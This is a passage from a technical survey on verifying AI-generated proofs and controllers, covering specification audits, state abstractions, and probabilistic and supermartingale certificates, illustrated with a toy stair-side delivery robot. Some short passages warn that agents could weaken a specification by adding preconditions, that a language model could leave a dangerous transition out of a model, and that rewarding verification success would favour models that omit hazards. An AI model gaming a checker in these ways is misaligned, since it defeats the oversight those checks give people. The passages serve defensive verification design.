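Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. ARIA is therefore funding tools to help people put unstated goals into words, show them edge cases and hidden assumptions, and point them to the decisions that most need attention. The tools should also record where each choice came from. The aim is for a small human team to audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the correctness of specifications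 as a separate problem. In its scheme, a public authority publishes a rule, such as a tax calculation, and an AI system proves that each answer complies with it. An error in the published rule would then affect every answer, even though each proof was valid.

There is little data on how fast people can audit specifications. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed two versions of each of 12 small programming tasks, one sound and one with a planted defect. All 24 versions had passed the verifier. The expert reported spending about five minutes on each pair. At that rate, a person could review 96 specifications in an eight-hour day. If agents wrote 5,000 a day, reviewing them would take about 52 people. This estimate is optimistic because the expert already knew where the defects were.

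*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code becomes a formality under such pressure and that agents should take over the reviewing. The argument is less convincing for specifications. An agent can compare code with a specification, but Lahiri points out that only the user can settle whether the specification is right.

Sampling gives limited assurance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) presents a benchmark of 4,404 task descriptions, written in prose rather than logic, and plans a human review of 80. All three AI reviewers had accepted every description. If people checked 80 at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3.7%, which would still allow up to about 160 faulty descriptions. The planned sample favours suspicious cases, which is better for finding errors but does not give an error rate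 for the whole set.

A more promising approach is to reduce what people have to read. Most specifications in a large proof describe internal parts of the system. People don't need to audit these separately, because if one is too weak to support the main claim, the proof of that claim fails. They still have to audit the main claim, every definition it uses and every assumption about the outside world. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen property of a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for its functions.

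This works only if the agents cannot change the main claim. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a program that compares each submission with a fixed specification. Agents may add intermediate steps to a proof, but the program rejects any new precondition, because adding one would make the problem easier. For the robot, such a precondition might be that the floor is dry.

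Agents can also prepare the remaining material for human reviewers. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into formal language, agents correct simple mistakes such as a wrong convention, and every corrected statement goes through the automatic checks again. For harder problems, such as an assumption missing from the original text, they send a human expert an analysis and a suggested fix. If a statement fails the checks, for instance because the source contains a misprint, only a human may approve it.

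## Reducing a large system to a learned abstraction

Ten variables with 100 possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. Storing one byte for each would take 100 million terabytes, so no tool can list them all. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. If position and speed vary continuously, the number of states is infinite.

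A smaller model can replace the large one in a safety claim only if it comes with a guarantee, which accurate predictions on test data do not provide. One kind of guarantee is that the small model covers every behaviour of the large one, so a proof that the small model is safe also applies to the large one. The other kind limits how far the probability of harm can differ between the two models.

### Bisimulation

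The robot's corridor of 100 equally slippery tiles could shrink to one state without changing the risk because the tiles are bisimilar. A bisimulation sorts states into groups so that any two states in a group have the same labels and, for every action, the same probability of moving into each group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives a version for planning problems, where states in the same group must also earn the same immediate reward. It traces the idea to lumpability, a condition from 1960 under which a Markov chain is still a Markov chain after its states are grouped.

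In *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026) point out that merging bisimilar states preserves the probability of every formula in linear temporal logic, but they consider bisimilarity too strict for many realistic models. For example, a tile with a slip chance of 0.1001 would have to stay separate from tiles with a slip chance of 0.1.

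The alternative preserves the answer for only one requirement, and the reduced chain may give wrong answers to any other question. Suppose every request must eventually receive a response. A request followed at once by its response has the same effect on this requirement as the response alone, so a program can replace the two transitions with one and drop the state between them. This reduced a six-state example to four states, although no two of the original states were bisimilar. On standard benchmarks, the method made checking up to 18 times faster than Storm alone.

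### How a small error grows

Approximate bisimulation lets the states in a group differ slightly. A common measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If two states differ only in their chance of slipping, 0.1 for one and 0.101 for the other, the total variation is 0.001.

Suppose that in every state the small model's probabilities for the next step are within ε of the large model's in total variation. Two simulations, one of each model, can then share their random choices so that they make different moves with probability at most ε at each step. As long as they have not separated, either both have reached harm or neither has. The probabilities of harm within H steps therefore differ by at most

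```
1 − (1 − ε)^H  ≤  Hε
```

As in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation for a world model, an ε of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.1 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the bound Hε is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The sharper expression on the left gives 0.63, which is also too large to prove a limit of 1%. To keep the error below 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most one in a million.

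The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every error pushes the risk in the same direction and that the task lasts all H steps. If trips can end early, the average number of steps can replace H. The toy robot takes about 1.2 steps per trip, so an ε of 0.001 changes its risk by at most 0.12 percentage points. But a real controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

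*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to allow for the abstraction's error, ε. One is to tighten the requirement. If the abstraction can understate the risk by up to 0.4 percentage points, its risk must be at most 0.6% to prove a limit of 1% for the full system. The other is to build the error into the abstraction, for example as intervals. A finer abstraction with a smaller ε may settle an inconclusive result, but according to Abate, current algorithms either take a long time to find a small abstraction or quickly produce a large one.

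### Grouping states that are not alike

Suppose half the tiles in the corridor have a slip chance of 0.05 and the other half 0.1. Treating the corridor as a single state with the average chance, 0.075, gives a risk of 1.6%, but a robot that always sets off from the slipperier tiles has a risk of 2.2%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging can make the result too high or too low, and that the error can't be bounded from the small model alone. Using the interval from 0.05 to 0.1 instead gives a risk between 1.0% and 2.2%, and a range calculated this way always contains the true value.

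They also test a third construction, in which the small model is a game. An opponent picks which of the grouped states the system is in, and the policy then picks an action. Intervals can combine the worst probability from one state with the worst from another, even if no single state has both. The game rules this out, and it produced the best policies in their experiments.

Schmidt and colleagues choose the groups using predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the variables, such as "the battery level is at least 1". Their method solves the large model, picks out the states with especially good or bad prospects, and finds the smallest combinations of predicates that guarantee those prospects. If the only concern is an empty battery, states that differ only in whether the taxi has a passenger can be merged. The method has to solve the large model before reducing it, and the search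 for combinations had a time limit of 12 hours. This work can still be worthwhile if the predicates are reusable, and those found on small models often worked on larger versions.

A group can also hide information that the policy needs. Suppose a group contains two states in which the robot is at an edge, one with stairs on its left and the other with stairs on its right. The lowest achievable risk is the same in both states, but no single turn is safe in both. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) presents an audit that uses the full states and a learned grouping to test whether the states in a group share at least one acceptable choice.

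The interval and game guarantees hold for any grouping, whether it comes from an algorithm, a person or a language model. A poor grouping widens the range but doesn't make it false. However, a trusted program still has to find the lowest and highest probabilities within each group. With 10²⁰ states, it would have to work with formulas instead of visiting each state.

### Refinement driven by counterexamples

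Another way to find predicates is to start with very few and add more when the small model fails. Suppose the robot shuts a gate at the top of the stairs before it drives away, and it cannot fall while the gate is shut. An abstraction that records only the robot's position has the same corridor state whether the gate is open or shut, so in the model the robot can shut the gate, drive to the edge and still fall.

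A program tries to replay this path in the large model. If the replay succeeds, the danger is real. Here it fails, so the counterexample is spurious: it exists only in the abstraction. The program adds the predicate "the gate is shut", which splits the corridor state in two, and checks the new abstraction. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (2025) proves for its class of systems that suitable predicates eliminate the spurious path. Another spurious path may then appear, and the loop can run for a long time. When the requirement is a probability limit, the program usually has to examine a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit.

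Language models are promising for choosing predicates, because a useless suggestion wastes time but cannot make an unsafe system pass. There is little published evidence of how well they do this. *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates* (2025) includes a small trial on a related task, describing how programs arrange data in memory. The language models handled simple structures such as doubly linked lists but failed on search trees, where their answers often broke the rules of the language or missed constraints. They did better when the prompt included the structure's usual name, which suggests that they relied partly on recall. The trial is too old to show what current models can do. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) applies language models to abstraction in automated planning.

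The safeguard disappears if the language model also writes the small model's transitions. The language model could leave out the route from the corridor to the edge, and no counterexample, real or spurious, would appear. An ordinary program should therefore derive the transitions from the large model.

### Neural abstractions

For systems that change continuously, a neural network can replace complicated equations. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a small network to predict a system's rate of change at sampled points. A solver then searches the whole region of interest for a point where the network is off by more than ε. Each time it finds one, they add that point and others nearby to the training data and resume training. The process ends when the solver proves that no such point exists.

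The abstraction consists of the network plus a disturbance that can take any value up to ε at any moment. Every path of the original system is also a path of the abstraction, because some permitted disturbance always makes up the difference between the network and the original equations. So if the abstraction cannot reach an unsafe state, neither can the original. An unsafe path in the abstraction may be spurious, meaning that the original system cannot follow it. A larger ε is easier to certify as a bound on the network's error, but it allows more spurious paths. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) examines this conflict.

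The network uses the relu function, so it divides the region into flat-sided pieces. The motion within each piece is linear, and existing tools can analyse it. A 26-neuron network for a jet engine model could have had 67 million pieces, one for each on-off pattern of its neurons, but it had only eight. Across six test models, the networks had 6 to 32 pieces, and the whole process took between 19 and 308 seconds. Flow*, an established tool, took 1.3 seconds on the jet engine model, compared with 215 seconds for the network method, but it could not verify four of the six models.

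These models had at most three variables, and the solver took most of the time. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids that solver. It divides the region into boxes and replaces the equations in each box with a linear approximation and a proven limit on its error. It then compares the network with this approximation, and splits the box if the result is inconclusive. The method certified a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, whereas the older solver had not finished after an hour. Size remains a problem, however. When a learned model of a three-variable chaotic system was compressed from 4.2 million parameters to about 67,000, checking the result took 89 hours.

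A network with a low average error can still exceed the error tolerance at some points. In one experiment, a network that predicted the next 50 states of a system had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on validation data, but the verifier found 29 points where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier certified 99.03% of the region, so an engineer could still use the network if the system never entered the remaining 0.97%.

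Error within a proved ε also accumulates over time. If the network's speed is off by up to 0.1 metres per second, its position can be off by 0.2 metres after two seconds, or by more if nearby paths diverge. Marzari and colleagues describe the same effect in the analysis of neural controllers, where the computed set of reachable states becomes more conservative as the time horizon grows. Abate and colleagues checked their six models over at most two units of time. Each check gave a yes-or-no answer, because these abstractions have no probabilities.

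### Latent models distilled from a policy

Neural abstractions require equations, or at least proven bounds on them. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, need only an environment in which to run a policy. They learn a latent MDP, a small model whose states are codes invented during training:

1. An ordinary trained policy runs in the environment, and a program records what happens.
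2. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it, learns to turn each continuous state into a string of 9 to 16 bits. This allows between 512 and 65,536 latent states. Some of the bits copy the safety labels, so that a safe state and an unsafe one never share a code.
3. During the same training, other networks learn the transition probabilities between codes and a simplified policy that sees only the code.
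4. The simplified policy runs in the original environment, and a program measures how well the latent MDP predicts the next code.
5. A model checker computes the probability of failure in the latent MDP.

Any guarantee applies only to the simplified policy, so that policy has to replace the original in deployment. In the experiments, the simplified policy eventually performed about as well as the original.

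The measured error is the transition loss L, the average total variation distance between the actual and predicted distributions of the next code. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the two models' failure probabilities differ by at most γL/(1 − γ), on average over the states the policy visits. These probabilities are discounted, so a failure after t steps counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps has a weight of 37%, and the multiplier γ/(1 − γ), which plays the same role as H in the earlier bound, is 99.

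*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improves the autoencoder's training. The earlier autoencoder tended to collapse, giving every state the same code, and its training objective was only a proxy for the error in the bound. The new objective targets that error directly, and the new method distils policies up to ten times faster. The latent MDPs for five standard control tasks had between 512 and 16,384 states. The computed discounted probability of failure was 3.2% for balancing a pole on a cart and 7.0% for landing a spacecraft.

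However, the estimated transition losses ranged from 0.13 to 0.65. Multiplying them by 99 gives bounds between 13 and 64 on a difference that cannot exceed 1, so the five failure probabilities are estimates without a useful guarantee. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would require a loss of about 0.0001.

Part of the problem is how the loss is estimated. Computing total variation would require many samples from each state, so the program instead records one minus the probability that the latent MDP gave to the code that actually came next. On average, this never understates the loss, but it counts genuine randomness as error. A perfect model of a fair coin would have an estimated loss of 0.5, and a perfect model of the robot's corridor, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would have one of 0.18. The latent MDPs may be much better than the bounds suggest, but this method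 cannot prove it.

Greater precision also takes far more steps. Delgrange and colleagues' formula requires about 33,000 steps to estimate the loss to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, and more than three trillion to estimate it to within 0.000001.

### When the policy or its surroundings change

The value of ε says little without its origin.

| Origin of ε | What it covers | If the policy changes | If the surroundings change |
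|---|---|---|---|
| A proof for a whole region | Every state in the region, and every action if the proof treats actions as inputs | It still holds for the covered actions while the system stays in the region | It holds only for disturbances that the proof allowed |
| Random samples, with a confidence level | The average over the distribution that supplied the samples | It can rise if the new policy favours badly modelled states | It needs new samples |
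| Measurements on the states a policy visited | Those states | It gives no assurance about states the old policy never reached | It describes only the old conditions |

A proof relates the abstraction only to a written model. Samples can come from the real system, but they cover less than a proof does. Delgrange and colleagues' estimate has a confidence level, but it is an average over the simplified policy's visits. Their bound for two particular states with the same code is weaker, because it grows as the policy visits them less often. If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in each state, the bound is 20,000 times the average bound. A cautious policy visits dangerous states least often, so the bound is weakest for those states.

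Suppose the robot spends 1% of its steps on a shortcut where the abstraction is off by 0.5, and the abstraction is exact everywhere else. The average error is 0.005. If a new policy spends half its steps on the shortcut, the average error rises to 0.25, even though the abstraction and the building haven't changed.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives a similar example. A warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor discovers a faster route. Its model predicts that the route is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange wants the estimate of abstraction error to be updated as the robot learns, so that the verifier can mark such a route as uncertified, reject the new policy or request more data. One possible basis is safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old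 one under every model that fits the data. Existing versions with practical algorithms need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite models.

For unfamiliar surroundings, Delgrange proposes that a language model write a new PRISM program from the robot's first observations. A model checker such as Storm would check the program against the specification, and the language model would revise the program in response. The robot would then act on the result and collect more data. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments. Like the repair loops described earlier, this process may remove a danger from the model instead of making the policy avoid it. Delgrange also suggests using successful verification as a reward for training the language model. Unless the reward also depends on predicting new observations, training would favour programs that leave out the forklifts.

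## Producing certificates for finite probabilistic models

If a computer can list all the states of a model, standard algorithms can produce a certificate for it without AI. The delivery robot's certificate assigned 0.022 to the corridor and 0.22 to the edge of the staircase, and the checker accepted it after two lines of arithmetic. Each line covers only one step, but together they bound the risk for trips of any length.

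### Why the inequalities prove an upper bound

Let x be a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each state, and let T be the set of target states, here only "fallen". The Bellman operator B turns x into a new list:

```
B(x)(s) = 1                                          if s is in T
B(x)(s) = max over actions a of  Σ P(s,a,s') × x(s')   otherwise
```

P(s,a,s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and the sum runs over all next states s'. The maximum gives the highest risk under any policy, and replacing it with a minimum gives the lowest. Once the policy is fixed, each state has only one action, so the maximum and minimum are the same. The checker tests whether B(x) ≤ x in every state.

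Suppose x passes. A list of zeros is certainly no larger than x. Raising a number in the input of B never lowers a number in its output, a property called monotonicity, so B(0) ≤ B(x) ≤ x. Applying B again gives B(B(0)) ≤ x, and so on without end. Each new list contains the probabilities of reaching the target within one more step. For the robot that always drives, they are:

| Steps allowed | Fall from the corridor | Fall from the edge |
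|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.0216 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.0216 | 0.21728 |

The numbers rise towards 1/46 and 10/46 and can never exceed 0.022 and 0.22, respectively. Every fall happens after finitely many steps, so these limits are the exact probabilities of ever falling.

Chatterjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which also shows what goes wrong with lower bounds. It concerns complete lattices, which are ordered sets where every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Lists of probabilities, compared state by state, form one. The theorem states that a monotone function F on a complete lattice has a least and a greatest fixed point (a fixed point is an x with F(x) = x), and that:

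```
least fixed point    = greatest lower bound of all x with F(x) ≤ x
greatest fixed point = least upper bound of all x with x ≤ F(x)
```

The true reachability probabilities are the least fixed point of B. Any list that B does not increase therefore lies on or above them.

### Lower bounds and ranking functions

Some requirements need a lower bound, for example that the driving robot reaches its dock at least 97% of the time. Making the dock the target and reversing the test to x ≤ B(x) is not enough to prove such a bound. The reversed test shows only that x is at most the greatest fixed point, and the true probabilities are the least one. A list with 1 for every state always passes, so the test would accept the claim that the robot is certain to dock, whether or not it is true.

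The state "fallen" causes the problem because it leads only back to itself, so its test is x(fallen) ≤ x(fallen). The value 1 passes this test even though a fallen robot never docks. This false value then spreads to the edge and the corridor.

A ranking function prevents this. It gives each state a whole number or infinity, with 0 for the target. Any other state with a finite rank must have a possible next state of lower rank. "Fallen" has no next state but itself, so its rank must be infinite. The certificate may give a positive probability only to states with a finite rank, so "fallen" gets 0:

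| State | Claimed probability of docking | Rank | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 0 | Target |
| Corridor | 0.978 | 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.782 = 0.9782, at least 0.978 |
| Edge | 0.782 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.978 = 0.7824, at least 0.782 |
| Fallen | 0 | ∞ | 0, at least 0 |

To see why this is enough, suppose a certificate passes but the probability it gives for some state is too high. Take a state where the excess over the true probability is largest. The excess there is at most the average excess of the next states, and none of them has a larger one, so they all have the same excess. The certificate gives this state a positive probability, so its rank is finite and one of the next states has a lower rank. The same argument applies to that state, and repeating it leads through states of lower and lower rank to the target. The target would then have the same excess, which is impossible because its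 true probability is 1.

A claim about every policy requires each available action to have some chance of lowering the rank. The waiting robot fails this requirement because waiting in the corridor always leaves it there. Without ranks, it would have passed, since 0.978 ≤ 0.978.

A claim that some policy docks with a given probability allows a subtler mistake, in which one action supports the probability and a different action supports the rank. Suppose a certificate gives 1 for the corridor and 0.8 for the edge. Waiting supports the 1, because it leads back to a state with the value 1. Driving supports the finite rank, because it can reach the dock in one step. But driving supports a probability of only 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so no single action supports both. The certificate therefore needs a witness strategy, a policy that achieves the claimed probability, and the checker tests the numbers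 and the ranks against that policy's actions. A trained policy can serve as the witness. The file can omit the strategy if the checker works out which actions support the claimed numbers and accepts only those when it tests the ranks.

The conditions for the four kinds of claim are:

| Claim | Condition on the numbers | Condition on the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| No policy exceeds x | B(x) ≤ x, with the maximum | None |
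| Some policy stays at or below x | B(x) ≤ x, with the minimum | None |
| Every policy achieves at least x | x ≤ B(x), with the minimum | Every action can lower the rank |
| Some policy achieves at least x | x ≤ B(x), with the maximum | An action that supports x can also lower the rank |

Chatterjee and colleagues give similar certificates for expected totals, such as time or energy. For example, the values 1.2 for the corridor and 1.96 for the edge prove that the driving robot's trips last at most 1.2 steps on average, since 1 + 0.1 × 1.96 = 1.196 ≤ 1.2 and 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96. Even an upper bound needs ranks here, because the total counts as infinite if a trip never ends.

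### Computing the numbers

The simplest source of a certificate is an exact solution. Policy iteration starts with some policy, solves its equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. If the arithmetic uses exact fractions, the result is a fixed point of B, so it passes the tests for upper and lower bounds. But the fractions can become very long.

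Most model checkers use ordinary floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and approximate the answer. Interval iteration is one such method. It first merges end components, which are groups of states that a policy can stay in forever, such as the corridor with its waiting action. It then applies B repeatedly to two lists, one that starts from 0 and one that starts from 1, until they nearly meet. For the driving robot's risk of falling, the upper list begins like this:

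```
corridor   1    0.1   0.1    0.028   0.028
edge       1    1     0.28   0.28    0.2224
```

Every column is a valid certificate, though the early ones are loose. The method can stop once the gap between the two lists is small enough. Chatterjee and colleagues required a relative difference of at most one in a million.

Rounding can spoil these certificates, because tests such as the corridor's in the fourth column, 0.1 × 0.28 ≤ 0.028, hold with nothing to spare. Safe rounding always rounds the upper list up and the lower list down. The bounds are then sure to be correct, but the two lists may take longer to meet or never get close enough. Smoothing moves each list only part of the way to its new value:

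```
new x = γ × x + (1 − γ) × B(x)
```

With γ = 0.05, the corridor's number moves from 0.1 to 0.0316 instead of 0.028. Its test becomes 0.028 ≤ 0.0316, which leaves room for a rounding error, but convergence is slower.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared exact policy iteration with seven variants of interval iteration, allowing 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run. The exact method's certificates were all valid, while plain interval iteration produced many invalid ones. The best variant used safe rounding with γ = 0.05. Together, it and the exact method certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances (the paper's description of the benchmark set adds up to 437), and each certified many that the other did not.

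Producing a certificate typically multiplied the running time by at most 2 for the exact method and by about 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out on models with more than 10 million.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a certificate checker from the formal development. The checker finished within a few seconds on models with about 100,000 states and usually within 30 seconds on models with a million. Reading the files was a major bottleneck. The shared binary format that Andriushchenko and colleagues propose might help, but the code that reads it would also have to be correct. The proofs do not cover that code or the construction of the list of transitions from a PRISM file.

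At these sizes there is little reason to have a language model guess the numbers, since a conventional algorithm finds them with modest extra computation.

### Farkas certificates

An older kind of certificate comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, such a set either has a solution or can be combined into a contradiction, but never both, so the solution or the contradiction is evidence of which case holds. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) uses the lemma to derive certificates for the same four kinds of claim.

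If the claim is that no policy exceeds a certain risk, the certificate is again one number per state with the same inequalities. If the claim is that some policy achieves a certain probability, it is one number for each pair of state and action, which can be read as the expected number of times that the policy takes that action there. Suppose someone claims that the robot can dock with probability at least 97%, and submits 1.08 for driving from the corridor and 0.1 for reversing from the edge. The checker confirms that the robot never leaves a state more often than it arrives, and that enough of the drives end at the dock:

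```
corridor:  1.08 ≤ 1 + 0.8 × 0.1         = 1.08
edge:      0.1  ≤ 0.1 × 1.08            = 0.108
dock:      0.9 × 1.08 = 0.972  ≥  0.97
```

The 1 in the first line marks the start of the trip. Ranks are unnecessary, but Funke and colleagues have to merge the end components first, and this step needs its own certificate if nobody trusts the program that does the merging. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates apply to the original model.

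Farkas certificates for lower bounds also help explain a result. The states to which the certificate assigns positive numbers form a witnessing subsystem, a part of the model that is enough to establish the bound. If the bound is on the probability that a robot falls, an engineer can see from a small subsystem how the robot can fall. Finding the smallest subsystem is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without loops, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

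### Several requirements at once

Suppose the robot must dock with probability at least 97% and avoid falling with probability at least 99%. Driving meets the first requirement and waiting meets the second, so each requirement has a valid certificate. But the two certificates rely on different policies, and no single policy meets both requirements.

Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to certify such a conflict by giving each requirement a weight. Let docking be worth 1 point and avoiding a fall 45 points. A robot that docks earns 46 points, a robot that waits forever earns 45, and a robot that falls earns 0. The numbers 45 for the corridor and 36 for the edge are then upper bounds on the average score of any policy:

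```
corridor, drive:         0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 36 = 45   at most 45   holds
corridor, wait forever:                        45   at most 45   holds
edge, reverse:           0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 0  = 36   at most 36   holds
```

A policy that met both requirements would score at least 0.97 + 45 × 0.99 = 45.52, so no such policy exists. When a policy that meets both requirements exists, the certificate lists how often the policy takes each action, as in the previous example, and the checker computes one total for each requirement.

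The experiments in that paper covered models with up to about 15,000 states. Solving the linear programs took less than two seconds on average for every model, but building the programs took up to 72 seconds. Storm solved most of the same problems in under a tenth of a second, without producing certificates.

A follow-up, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, adds ω-regular properties, which are requirements on endless behaviour, such as the robot returning to its charger infinitely often. The method combines the model with an automaton that tracks progress on each requirement. It then finds the largest end components, works out which requirements a policy can satisfy by staying in each one, and merges each into a single state. This reduces the problem to reaching the right components.

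The certificate contains separate evidence for each step. To show that the states of a component can all reach each other, it gives every state two distances, one to a chosen reference state and one from it. Ranks show that no larger component exists. For about 88% of the models, certifying the components added less than 25% to the time needed to find them. Producing the whole certificate at most doubled the running time for many queries, though a few took much longer. The certificate's size grows in proportion to the combined model but exponentially with the number of requirements, so a specification with dozens of clauses could be impractical to certify.

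A certificate can also guide a system while it runs. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, extend certificates to games in which an opponent controls part of the environment. They treat a certificate as describing many acceptable strategies instead of one. For example, the robot's certificate for a 2.2% risk permits both driving and waiting in the corridor. Engineers could then retrain the policy without a new safety proof, as long as it chooses only permitted actions. Goals such as docking need further rules to prevent endless waiting. By design, the method does not capture every acceptable strategy.

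### When one number per state is too many

Storing one number per state is manageable for the trained bridge policy's 27,856 states, but not for a model with 10²⁰ states. Chatterjee and colleagues leave to future work a more efficient format and methods that avoid listing every state.

Leaving states out can shorten a certificate. In an upper bound, the checker can assign every omitted state the value 1, treating harm from that state as certain. The inequality for that state then holds automatically, so only the listed states need checking. If the policy leaves the listed states on one trip in 1,000, the omission adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the bound. In a lower bound, omitted states count as 0, as in a witnessing subsystem. An AI system could predict which states to list, and a poor prediction would loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Omitting states helps most when the policy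 is fixed, because a claim about all policies must also cover any that go straight to the omitted states.

Another way is to replace the list with a formula. Suppose a robot has n tiles left to cross and falls with probability 0.001 on each. The formula x(n) = 0.001 × n passes the test for every n from 1 to 1,000, since

```
0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 × (n − 1)  =  0.001 × n − 0.000001 × (n − 1)  ≤  0.001 × n
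```

The formula correctly gives 0 when no tiles are left. If the state also records the battery level, the time and the contents of ten parcels, and none of these affects the robot's movement, the same formula applies to every combination of their values.

Language models could plausibly write such formulas, a task that resembles finding the right induction hypothesis in mathematics. If a low battery makes the robot more likely to slip, a formula that leaves out the battery level will fail in some state, and the language model can use that state to revise the formula. Language models could also propose the weights for conflicting requirements, which are hard to guess but easy to test.

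The check becomes harder, however. A program has to prove an inequality for every combination of values, using algebra or an automated solver, instead of doing one sum per state. It also needs the transitions as formulas. A PRISM file already provides these, so the program could prove one inequality per command, under that command's condition, instead of one per state. We would then no longer need to trust the code that builds the full list of transitions, but we would need to trust the solver, unless it produced a proof that a simpler program could check. Andriushchenko and colleagues' file format stores the states one by one, and they mention symbolic expressions only as a possible extension.

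In an irregular model, the risk can depend on the variables in ways that no simple expression captures, so a short formula with a useful bound may not exist. The proof is harder when a trained neural network picks the actions, because the inequality must hold for the action it picks in every state, and proving that requires reasoning about the network itself.

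## Training certificates for continuous systems

When position, speed or temperature varies continuously, a certificate must be a formula or a trained neural network instead of a list of numbers. The inequality is the same as in a finite model, but it must hold at infinitely many points.

### Supermartingale certificates

Suppose the delivery robot is driving away from the top of the stairs. Each second it gets 10 centimetres further from the edge with probability 0.6 and slips back 10 centimetres with probability 0.4. Its distance x from the edge, in metres, can be any positive number, and the robot falls if x drops to zero or below. Take the function

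```
V(x) = (2/3)^(10x)
```

A step away from the edge multiplies V by 2/3, and a slip multiplies it by 3/2. The average factor is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1, so V stays the same on average wherever the robot is. V is at least 1 once the robot has fallen, and at most 0.0174 when it is a metre or more from the edge. A robot that starts at least a metre away therefore falls with probability at most 1.74%, however long it drives.

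V is an example of a supermartingale certificate for safety, which is a function with four properties:

```
V(s) ≥ 0                    in every state
V(s) ≥ 1                    in every unsafe state
V(s) ≤ β                    in every starting state
E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s)     in every safe state
```

E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen in the next step. We can see why the probability of harm is at most β by imagining that each run halts as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs starts at β or less and never rises, so it is still at most β after n steps. V is at least 1 for every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 for the rest, so at most a fraction β of the runs can have become unsafe. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most β. The toy robot's list of numbers, with 0.022 for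 the corridor and 0.22 for the edge, is a certificate of this kind with β = 0.022.

Some systems, such as the robot that keeps starting new trips until it falls, have no useful certificate for unlimited time. Engineers can still bound the risk over N steps by letting the expected value of V rise by up to c at each step, which gives a bound of β + cN. If c is one in a million, 1,000 steps add 0.1 percentage points to the bound.

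### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Control engineers have long used similar functions for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function is like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path, so the system settles at the resting point. A barrier certificate separates the starting states from the unsafe states with a boundary that no path can cross.

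Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example with two variables. The system starts within 0.6 of the point (0, 0), and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Their certificate is

```
W(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁² − x₂²
```

W is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around (0, 0) and negative outside it. All the starting states lie inside the circle, and all the unsafe states lie outside it. On the circle, the controller always pushes the system inwards, so no path can leave it.

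### The learner–verifier loop

For a complicated system, nobody may know what formula to try, so researchers began to train neural networks as certificates. In 2022, Lechner and colleagues were among the early users of this method for systems with randomness. As with neural abstractions, a verifier searches the whole region for violations, and each one it finds goes back into the training data. Here the program computes or estimates the expected value of V after one step from each sampled state, and training reduces violations of the four conditions. Abate describes training as using samples of the system's behaviour, and verification as using full knowledge of the model.

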